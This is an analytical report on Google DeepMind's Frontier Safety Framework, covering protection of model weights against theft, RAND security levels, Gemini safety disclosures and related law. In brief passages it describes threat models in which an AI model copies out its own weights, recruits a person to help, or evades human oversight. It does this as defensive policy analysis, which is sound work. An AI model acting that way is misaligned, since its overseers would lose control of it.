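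A model that speeds up AI research gets stronger protection because a thief could use it to build more powerful models and gain the other dangerous abilities. In version 2.0, Google recommended SL3 for such models, arguing that their theft could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

Version 3.0 kept this argument and added one against a higher security level. Google expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. This is plausible for a thief who lacks the internal tools, data and huge numbers of chips that Google's researchers use. But a rival AI company or a state with its own AI programme could connect the stolen model to similar systems.

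Google justifies a lower security level for CBRN weapons by considering who would benefit most and how good they are at theft. The same reasoning should justify a higher level for AI research, because the main beneficiaries of a model that accelerates it would be those with plenty of computing power and skilled engineers. They include the states best able to steal the model, and SL3 is not meant to stop state-backed operations.

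The framework raises its recommendation to Level 4 for a model that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. A thief with enough computing power might use it to quickly develop AI far beyond the other CCLs. Google says this could be "catastrophic" without an effective defence, and accepts that security may substantially slow innovation. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt Level 4.

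The reasoning fits the strictness of the recommendation better than in any other case, but it may justify an even higher level. A state that understood such a model's capabilities would probably make stealing it a top priority. That would be an OC5 operation, which only SL5 is meant to withstand. Google has not explained why it stops at SL4. It may have thought SL5 impractical, as RAND did in 2024. Tier 4 in version 1.0 was roughly equivalent to SL5, but later versions don't recommend a level that high for any CCL.

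Google says that security mitigations also protect against a model copying its own weights out, and since version 3.0 its argument for Level 4 has included "AI systems" among the possible actors. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its framework specifically for this part of the FSF, but says it uses RAND's levels because they are the most useful reference available. A model running inside Google's systems already has some access and can operate continuously, so it does not fit neatly into attacker classes based on staff numbers and budgets.

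### Adopting RAND's goals without its benchmarks

In all three versions that use RAND's levels, a footnote limits what Google means by them. In version 3.1, a level indicates security "generally aligned" with the corresponding RAND level. Google says it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks of concrete measures, and cites RAND's caution against treating the benchmarks as a standard.

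This choice makes sense, partly because RAND drew up its lists in 2024, and both attacks and defences will change. Google also designs its own chips and much of its own software, so it may have a better way to achieve the same protection. With a rigid list, Google might spend money on measures that add little protection.

Without a list of measures, it is hard to check whether Google has reached a level, because an auditor has to predict whether an attack would fail. This is hardest at the higher levels, where failure would be most serious. To test SL2, a company could hire a skilled professional for several weeks and see how far they got, but a realistic test of SL4 would need something like 100 specialists working for a year with the resources of a state.

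RAND never defined level 2+, so the part that Google added has no RAND goal, and Google's six measures are only examples of what the level "may include". A company could leave out any one of them and still say it had reached 2+.

Google also promises to collect less evidence about security than about deployment. When a model reaches a CCL, the deployment mitigations need a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body has to review it before external release. For security, Google says it carries out penetration tests and other assessments and uses the results to improve its infrastructure. It does not require a similar written argument that the weights are safe from the attackers a security level is meant to stop.

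It is also unclear who decides. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named bodies that could approve a response plan, such as its AGI Safety Council, but version 3.1 refers only to internal governance functions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI member, calls the new governance section "thin" because it does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

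RAND meant its scale to be a common language, but Google has adopted the level numbers without the measures that would help outsiders interpret them. Google could keep its flexibility and still publish which benchmark measures it uses, which it has replaced and why. Outsiders could then ask about specific measures for a particular model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

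### SAIF as the means of implementation

Version 3.1 is the first to name SAIF. In the section on security mitigations, Google writes that it uses SAIF and its "common security infrastructure" to implement "state-of-the-art security mitigations". It describes SAIF as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails, and briefly lists the framework's six elements.

This connects Google's general security guide only loosely to its policy on dangerous models. SAIF has no security levels, and Google doesn't say which SAIF controls belong to which FSF level, so the sentence would be equally true whatever level Google had reached.

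The reference to Google's common security infrastructure probably matters more in practice, because the company would use that infrastructure to enforce limits on access to the weights.

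## DeepMind's case for shared standards and the exceptions it keeps

Google recommends security levels for the whole industry because it thinks one company's protection achieves little alone. A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model, and if several companies have such models, the thief can target the company with the weakest security. In its February 2025 post on version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind called weight security a "collective-action problem" and urged all frontier developers to work faster towards common standards. In version 3.1 (2026), Google still expects its recommendations to be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

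### Four developers and one thief

Google gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and each has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen over some period. Suppose also that a theft at one company doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 76%.

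If one of the four developers cuts its risk of theft to 5%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 67%, but if all four do so, it falls to 19%.

| Developers that have cut their risk to 5% | Chance of at least one theft | Drop due to the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | |
| One | 67% | 9 points |
| Two | 56% | 12 points |
| Three | 40% | 16 points |
| Four | 19% | 21 points |

(Because of rounding, a drop can differ by a point from the gap between two rows.)

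The same investment benefits the public more than twice as much when the other three companies have already made it. One developer's improvement changes the outcome only if nobody steals a model from the others, and such theft becomes less likely as their security improves.

A common standard could help here. Suppose each developer would adopt strict security only for a drop of at least 15 points. The first to adopt it would get a drop of only 9, so nobody would go first. But once two developers had strict security, the third could get a drop of 16 points and the fourth 21, so both would join. The four could therefore get stuck with weak security even though all of them would prefer strict security everywhere.

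In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed this condition in version 3.0 that September. The remaining claim, that one company's security does limited good alone, is easier to defend because a company can believe it and still provide that security. However, the exceptions discussed below bring back some of the condition.

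Assuming that thefts are independent probably overstates how much one developer can reduce the overall risk by acting alone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that if only one developer protects its model, an adversary can switch to a less secure one. A thief who gives up on the well-guarded company has more time for the other three, so the overall risk might stay above 67%.

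### When one developer's security counts in full

The argument is weaker when few developers have a model worth stealing. If only one company has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), cutting its risk from 30% to 5% lowers the overall risk by 25 percentage points, because no other company has an equivalent model to steal. Some company has to reach each CCL first, and until a rival catches up, whether the capability gets out depends only on the leader's security. Even if the lead lasts only six months, preventing a theft gives defenders that time to prepare.

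This matters most for the CCL at which a model can automate AI research. Google wants the whole field to adopt Level 4 at that CCL, but a company with such a model may pull ahead of its rivals, and would then get the full benefit of Level 4 without waiting for them to adopt it.

The example also treats one theft as just as bad as four. This is about right if the first thief posts the weights online. But an intelligence agency would probably keep them to itself, and a second theft by a different group would then create a new danger. If the harm grows with the number of groups holding a model, the expected number of thefts is a better measure. It starts at 1.2 in the example and falls by 0.25 each time a developer cuts its risk, whatever the others do.

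Developers also have a commercial reason to guard their weights. Shah and colleagues mention protecting intellectual property as well as preventing misuse. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would want to keep it from competitors even if no rival took security seriously. This is unlikely to be enough, though, because most of the harm from a stolen model might fall on people outside the company.

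### When Google would accept weaker security

Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL can go ahead if its weights have the recommended protection, or if Google "otherwise" judges their security adequate. Google can also adjust the recommended levels themselves. It gives these examples of what might justify less:

- Its existing security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
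- Other publicly available models have much the same capabilities and weaker security, so extra protection would achieve little.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Since these are only examples, Google could also accept weaker security for other reasons.

The comparison with similar models could keep the whole industry at a low level of security. Suppose four developers protect their weights at Level 2, and all their models then reach the CCL for accelerating AI research, for which Google recommends Level 3. Google could call its security adequate because it matches that of the other three, and they could do the same if they had the same rule. All four would then stay at Level 2 while sincerely supporting a common standard of Level 3.

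The rule could lower security. Google does not say whether it would compare its model with the best-protected similar model, the average or the worst. If matching the worst is enough, one developer who protects a model carelessly could give all the others an excuse to protect theirs less.

It is also unclear how Google would make the comparison, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. The published safety policies that METR compared contain commitments but do not show what the companies have built.

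The exception does respond to a real problem. A company that accepts slower research for better security could lose ground to a less careful rival, and the public might gain little in the meantime. Google could address that problem with a narrower exception, such as one that expires after six months or applies only if Google's security matches that of its best-protected rival.

The exception for capabilities that are already public makes more sense, at least if "publicly available" means that anyone can download the weights. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equivalent is free. But Google doesn't define the term, and people also call a model publicly available when they can use it only through a website. In that case, a thief who steals a similar model gets a copy without the company's safeguards, which the public does not have.

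Google has also changed the conditions for this exception. The example in version 2.0 involved widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The example in version 3.1 instead requires that the public models have weaker security. A public model that had already helped someone cause severe harm could therefore fit the newer example, though it would not have fit the older one.

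*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI member, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This is a particular problem for the exceptions. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But if it has used an exception, it has already judged the risk acceptable, so it might see nothing to report.

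### Proportionality and the cost to innovation

Google justifies this flexibility by saying that the burden of a security measure should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, made a similar point about regulation at an AI summit in Dublin in autumn 2026. He called for a certification process "proportionate with the risks" that could change quickly with the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He was responding to hacking by AI agents rather than to stolen weights.

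Shah and colleagues add that precautions against future risks rest on limited evidence, so some will prove disproportionate or unnecessary. For most risks, they would take some precautions but rely mainly on releasing the technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. They reject this approach for severe harms, where waiting for conclusive evidence could be disastrous. Their argument therefore supports choosing precautions carefully and adopting them before anyone steals a dangerous model.

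Protecting model weights can slow innovation. For example, Shah and colleagues explain that training models inside hardware enclaves would require large changes to infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults in a model. Protecting a finished model while it answers users is easier, so a company might reasonably use enclaves for its products years before it uses them for training.

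Strict security also slows research less when a company designs its tools well. Like RAND, Shah and colleagues want researchers to work through interfaces that stop them from taking the weights. Google recommends lower security levels partly because strict security slows innovation. As better interfaces reduce that slowdown, the same reasoning should lead to higher levels.

### Gemma and open release

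Google already publishes the weights of its Gemma models for anyone to download, so security against theft is irrelevant for them. These releases don't necessarily rely on the exception, because a model below every CCL doesn't need one. The exception would let Google publish a model above a CCL if it judged the benefits to be greater than the risks.

Hassabis has suggested keeping open models behind the best closed ones. A listener's notes on an interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, report that he considered openness safe at the time but expected it to become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems became more agentic. Companies might then publish only models about a year behind the frontier, which is roughly what Google does with Gemma, according to the notes. He called open release "a one-way door", because a company can't recall the weights.

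A one-year delay gives defenders time, but it does not limit what open models will eventually be able to do. If Google's best closed model reached a CCL today, an open model a year behind could reach it next year. Google would then have to withhold that model or decide that the benefits of publishing it were worth the risk. In July 2026, Hassabis warned that open models could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and even graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

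Tests before release reduce the risk but can miss abilities that users discover later. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold with techniques such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step. If users discovered such abilities in a closed model, the developer could add safeguards or restrict access, but it would be too late to do so with an open one.

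### Weight security in the 2025 AGI safety paper

The April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its authors include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as well as Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn, who both helped lead the work on version 2.0 of the framework, so the paper is also a joint statement of their views on weight theft.

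Shah and colleagues would protect a model at every stage, from its training data to its use in products. They expect attackers to be most interested in the weights after training has finished. Their proposed defences have three layers:

- **Access control:** So many teams work on a large model that many people end up with access to its weights. The developer should give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they do. A dedicated team should look for permissions to remove and for unusual behaviour, which might show that an outsider has tricked an employee.
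- **Hardened systems:** The developer should monitor the systems that train and run the model, and find and fix any improper storage of weights. Other software should reach the model only through a narrow interface.
- **Encrypted processing:** The developer should use confidential computing to protect the weights from insiders or intruders who got past the other defences.

The interface itself can leak information. Shah and colleagues warn of model extraction and distillation, but suggest that safety training might make distillation less useful for copying dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, someone trying to copy it gets no answer to train on. Refusals don't provide this protection once someone has stolen the weights.

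Like CoSAI, they recommend treating the AI system as a possible insider threat, in case it has harmful aims. For example, a model might recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights. In one respect, restricting an AI system should be easier than restricting an employee, because it will probably do more specialised work and so need fewer permissions.

Shah and colleagues describe their approach as a research agenda, and much of their section on weights is about what developers should do. The section is therefore poor evidence of what Google had already done. In a post about the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it was "exploring" measures against misuse, including security mechanisms to keep malicious actors from getting raw access to weights.

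### Hassabis on state theft and a standards body

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 28 February 2024, before Google had published any version of the framework, Hassabis said that rogue states and other dangerous actors would have "a lot of incentive" to steal weights. He thought Google was well placed to stop them because DeepMind had its own protections behind those of the wider company. He said these defences were "already the best in the world" but warned against complacency.

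This confidence deserves some scepticism, because Google had discovered Linwei Ding's long-running theft only two months earlier. Hassabis may not have known about the case.

He also expected to want air gaps, which cut a system off from outside networks, "in the next three, four, five years", meaning between early 2027 and early 2029. He thought all frontier developers should take such measures. RAND requires complete isolation only at SL5, which is above any level Google's framework recommends. Google does not say how completely weights should be isolated at Level 4.

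The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers had access to the weights, and asked about a system in which nobody could take them out alone. Hassabis replied that Google gave access only to people who needed it, but that security had to be balanced against "collaboration and speed of progress". He thought access would become a more important question as models grew more capable. The later framework follows the same logic and does not limit single-person access until Level 3.

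More than two years later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis argued that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the US government. Axios reports that developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country.

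Compulsory tests would address part of the collective-action problem, because each developer would know that its competitors had to meet the same standard. But the tests would mainly examine what models can do and how well their guardrails work. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, frontier developers would only be "encouraged" to keep their internal security up to standard and vet key staff. A developer with poorly protected weights might therefore still pass. The tests would also come shortly before release, when the finished weights may already have been stored for weeks.

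To deal with theft, the body would need to inspect how developers protect their weights, preferably during training. It could then make a minimum level of security a condition of selling in the United States. A requirement would fit DeepMind's argument better than leaving security voluntary.

Such a rule would still do little to constrain a developer that did not need the American market. ITPro questions why foreign companies would submit to US approval and notes that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. If three of the four developers in the example met the stricter standard and one did not, the chance of at least one theft would be 40%, about twice what it would be if all four met it.

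## What outsiders can check about the security of Gemini

Under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the security level Google recommends for a model's weights depends on the model's results in tests for dangerous abilities. To judge whether Google follows its recommendations, an outsider has to know which Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) a model has reached and which security level its weights have. Google publishes a good deal about test results but much less about security levels.

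| Model | Help with CBRN weapons | Help with cyberattacks | What Google discloses about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided, later judged not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Security "aligned with RAND SL2" |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | A list of measures, no level |
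| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | A reference to the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching the CCL | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching the CCL | No section heading on weights in the chapter on mitigations |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

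Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google then published a six-page model card. According to Fortune, the company called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found the card's information on safety tests "meager".

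In August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Fortune (2025) reported. They also complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that the institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The dispute was about tests, but the delay in publishing the results also kept outsiders from working out which security level Google's own framework recommended for the model's weights.

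Google eventually concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed its CCLs for cyberattacks, AI research or deceptive alignment, according to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. The model had reached the lower alert threshold for help with cyberattacks.

### Deep Think and the one statement of a level

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google tested this version in full because it differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

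The most important result concerned CBRN weapons. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside tried to get the model's help with every stage of an attack, based on what a poorly funded attacker would need. They estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found it substantially more helpful than searching the web at some stages. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but that determining whether it had reached the CCL would require more study.

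Google released the model anyway, with additional safeguards. It wrote in the card that its security mitigations "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", the level that version 2.0 of the framework recommended for this CCL. Outsiders need this kind of disclosure because it names a level on a published scale, and Google made it while it was still uncertain whether the model had reached the CCL.

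The claim is still only one sentence, and Google doesn't list the measures behind it or name anyone who checked them. "Aligned with" is also vague, especially because Google adopts RAND's goals without its benchmarks. An outsider can therefore compare the claimed level with the recommended one, but can't check whether the claim is true.

The card gives far more detail about safeguards on how people use the model. Google describes filters on dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and its power to close accounts. It also wrote a safety case that relied on these safeguards and on tests of them. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch.

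### A list of measures for Gemini 3 Pro

Three months later, Google published a separate 25-page safety report for its next major model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model had reached no CCL. Google had left open in August whether Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold, and after further analysis it judged that it had not.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions. One reason may be that version 3.0 of the framework had changed the definition of the CCL, which now refers to additional severe harm instead of a greater ability to cause mass casualties. Google considers the new definition better calibrated to the real world. Google may well be right, since experts found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information and left out details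 an attacker would need. But Google does not report how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old definition, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affected the result.

The cyber results are easier to follow. Google used two sets of tasks:

- **Individual skills:** Twelve hard challenges each test one step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the eleven through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them.
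- **Whole attacks:** Thirteen newer challenges require several steps in a row, such as finding a weakness, exploiting it, exploring the network and exploiting another. The model completed none of them.

The model's results on the first set put it over the alert threshold, but Google concluded from the second set that it was still below the CCL. Outsiders can at least see this reasoning and ask whether thirteen failures are enough to support it.

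The passage on weight security is much less detailed. Google writes that it protects the model's parameters from "unauthorized access, releases and theft" and lists identity and access management, physical security, red teaming, protection of staff devices, hardened infrastructure, rewards for people who report flaws, and threat detection and response. It also says it has several tiers of security and matches them to the risk, but doesn't say which tier Gemini 3 Pro is in.

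A company could truthfully give this list at almost any of RAND's levels. "Identity and access management" could mean that a thousand employees can read the weights after logging in, or that ten can work with them through software that prevents copying. Google did not break its framework by leaving out the level, because the framework recommends one only for models that have reached a CCL. But Google had named a level for Deep Think while that model's status was uncertain, and there is no obvious security reason not to do so again, since learning that the weights have SL2 protection would tell an attacker very little.

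### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the tests that matter for higher levels

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains nothing on weight security. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its tests and mitigations. The CCL findings were the same as before: the model reached the cyber alert threshold but crossed no CCL. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents closely, complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its frontier safety tests but given only a quick summary.

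The card does show that Gemini is getting better at AI research, the ability for which Google recommends its highest security levels, 3 and 4. Google measures this ability with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means matching a carefully written human solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

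Google still placed the model below the alert threshold. This may be consistent with the result, because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of a researcher's work, as Google had already said in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Readers can see that the model beats the human solution on average, but because the card doesn't give the threshold as a number, they have to trust Google that the result isn't close enough to the threshold to call for a response.

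The documents became less frequent as well as less specific. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed the Gemini 3 Pro report as its only full safety report, although it had since published cards for several newer models. Referring back to an old report is reasonable if nothing has changed, but a lot that affects security might have changed in those months, including who has access to the weights and how skilled the attackers are.

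### What Google found about Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and first gave it to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, with developers and the public to follow. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), those defenders and Google's internal teams get a version without cyber guardrails. Google also takes part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

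Google says Argon can find serious software flaws, confirm that they are real and repair them without human help. In one case, it found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed this flaw. A thief with a copy of the weights could use the same capability to look for flaws that hospitals have not yet repaired.

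The safety report came out in October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the model card to 13 October. Google DeepMind allows a release to a small number of trusted testers without a full capability assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. An early release to selected users therefore does not by itself show that Google has completed the tests, although there is no sign that it used this exception for Argon.

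The report is 217 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its main finding. Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

- the CCL for help with high-impact cyberattacks;
- the CCL for CBRN weapons, with respect to biological information;
- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model that might evade human oversight.

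For both of the CCLs, version 3.1 of the framework recommends Security Level 2+. For the tracked level it gives no number.

"Unmitigated" refers to the model before Google added safeguards. A stolen copy could be close to that, without the filters and monitors that Mowshowitz describes. Google also filters dangerous material out of the training data, which would still limit a stolen copy, at least until the thief trained it on the missing material.

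In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a CCL, it would label the model as having reached it and apply the matching mitigations. For Argon, Google says only that it can't rule out that the model is "approaching" one. The framework recommends Level 2+ for a model that has reached the CCL, so Google could argue that the recommendation does not yet apply. That would be a weak reason to wait, because Google also promises to apply mitigations before a model reaches a CCL "where appropriate", and two near misses in the same model seem like a good reason to do so.

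For AI research, however, Google reports in two headings that it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even though parts of the work are becoming automated. If so, Argon has not reached the CCLs for AI research, and Google's framework does not call for Level 3 or 4.

### Whether Argon's weights have Level 2+

The "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on model training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's wishes), and trusted access. No heading in the chapter mentions the theft or protection of weights.

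The headings are not enough to tell whether Google applied Level 2+. The statement about Deep Think was a single sentence in a section on CBRN weapons, and a similar sentence about Argon could be almost anywhere in the 217 pages. Mowshowitz goes through the chapter section by section and mentions no measure to protect the weights, but he was summarising and could have left one out, since most of his readers care more about how the model behaves.

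He also notes that Google keeps the whole chapter vague to protect trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified, because a precise description of how Google stores its weights would help a thief plan an attack. But that risk comes from the details, so it doesn't explain why readers should have to search for the security level.

Argon's report has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The earlier reports also describe outside experts testing what Google's models could do. But Google gave no results from any attempt by outsiders to reach the weights. The only related information is the framework's general statement about penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in.

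Mowshowitz's broader worry is that Google and its main competitors increasingly run many tests and then reach an overall judgement. He thinks this works for a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" without one, though he finds the practical decisions so far reasonable. Relying on a company's judgement is a bigger problem for security, because readers of the reports can at least see many of the scores from these tests, while they have less evidence about security.

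### What the law requires in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Part of the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. Gemini's weights count as unreleased because Google has never published them, even though millions of people use the model.

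The law lets the company choose its own security level and measures, but the state can fine it for not following the framework it has published. The exact wording of the FSF therefore matters more than it did when the document was purely voluntary. The FSF does not promise Level 2+ for every model at a CCL, because it also allows any security that Google "otherwise" considers adequate. If a model fell short of Level 2+, a regulator would have to show that Google's judgement was wrong or that it never made one, either of which is harder to prove than a missing measure.

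Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for legal compliance, but Google has not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI author, notes this difference and finds that the new version of the framework makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its legal duties. When one document covers both safety commitments and legal compliance, outsiders don't have to guess which promises are binding. But a company's lawyers may want to remove ambitious promises from a document that regulators can enforce.

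### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice, which Google has signed, explains how a company can show that it complies. Under the code, a company sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

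This is very close to Level 2+, which Google describes as covering insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google introduced the level in April 2026, after signing the code, and plausibly had the code in mind. The aim of preventing unauthorised modification, also new in version 3.1, matches SB 53. If this explanation is right, legal pressure has raised Google's stated standard for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation above the SL2 it previously recommended.

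Google's level covers attackers only up to non-state groups, while the code also covers other attackers that a company should expect. These could include more capable attackers as models become more valuable. But Google specifies that the non-state groups may be well resourced, and the code does not.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an invented developer, shows what compliance might look like. Its measures for unreleased weights include encrypting them, limiting unmonitored access by staff and reducing the risk from insiders.

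Google could meet the access criterion at Level 2+ even if a trusted researcher acting alone could still copy the weights, because access counts as monitored when the system records it.

METR also exempts developers from the requirements unless their model is at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is similar to Google's exception for capabilities that are already public, but METR's exemption is more precise because it refers to open weights.

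The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from a provider, so officials could learn which measures protect a model like Argon without Google having to publish them. This is probably the best way to really check those measures, since it doesn't reveal them to thieves. The public would benefit only indirectly, though, unless the Commission announced a conclusion or imposed a fine.

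### What outside ratings measure

Several organisations compare AI companies, but their ratings don't always measure security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers test their models for dangerous abilities, including whether each company tested the same version that it released. This helps readers judge CCL findings, and therefore which security level a model should have, but it does not measure how hard the weights would be to steal.

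Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. The institute's sheet is from November 2025 and covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with its much longer safety report, in the same month.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* uses a set of indicators to score what Google discloses about its models. Google received no point on the indicator for how it pays for licensed data, because it does not publish that information. It also received none on the indicator for its main sources of new data made by people, and cited "safety and security reasons" for withholding part of the answer. The method is clear and easy to check, but it measures disclosure rather than protection. On a question about security, a company that described weak controls could therefore outscore one that guarded its weights well but published nothing about how.

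The AI Agent Index has a similar limit, because it relies heavily on what developers publish. It records that, according to Google, outside raters help test the Gemini app for unknown problems. It also records that Google doesn't name these raters, so outsiders can't ask them what they were allowed to examine or how long they had.

Only someone with access to Google's systems could credibly rate the security of Gemini's weights. Google has already arranged such a review for Private AI Compute, which NCC Group conducted and which has been published. A similar review of the systems that store Gemini's weights could omit details that would help a thief and still state which security level the reviewers tested and whether they thought Google had reached it.

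## Whether these frameworks address theft by states

SL4 is the lowest of RAND's security levels meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. To prepare a developer for theft by such a service, a framework should name the attacker, state what the protection must achieve, cover the main ways the weights could be stolen, and give outsiders a way to check the protection. SAIF, CoSAI's guidance and version 3.1 of the FSF each do some of this.

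### Who the attacker is

SAIF's entry on model exfiltration describes attackers by their position, such as employee or intruder, not by their skill or budget. In its implementation guide, Google lists supply chain attacks and access management among the concerns SAIF addresses, but tells each organisation to work out which threats matter to it.

CoSAI's Risk Map classifies attacks by method rather than by attacker. It matches model exfiltration to ATLAS techniques that either a lone criminal or an intelligence agency could use, so a company learns what might happen to its model but not how skilled or persistent the thief might be.

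The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is more specific. Google DeepMind aims Level 2+ at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and mentions state attackers directly only once, when explaining its cyber recommendation. It also suggests that red teams at Level 2+ simulate advanced persistent threat groups, and RAND gives state actors as its example of such groups. A Level 2+ exercise might therefore imitate a state's hackers, although Google doesn't claim that the level would stop them.

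Other developers set different limits. The table is based on the policies METR compared in December 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

| Developer | Attackers named in its policy on weights |
|---|---|
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes using broad, non-targeted techniques |
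| G42, an Emirati company | At its two highest levels, concerted attempts with support from state programmes |

Anthropic's wording is the most informative about states because it distinguishes those that try common techniques on many companies at once, which it includes, from those that develop a new attack for a particular target, which it leaves out. Google could make a similar distinction for Level 2+. G42's aim is the most ambitious, but naming a powerful attacker in a policy doesn't show that the company can stop one.

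### What the protection has to achieve

Google sets no security outcome in SAIF. A company can follow all six elements without ever deciding whom it wants to keep out.

The FSF adopts RAND's goals, so the aim of Level 4 does concern states. RAND defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The word "standard" excludes the few operations to which a leading state gives the highest priority.

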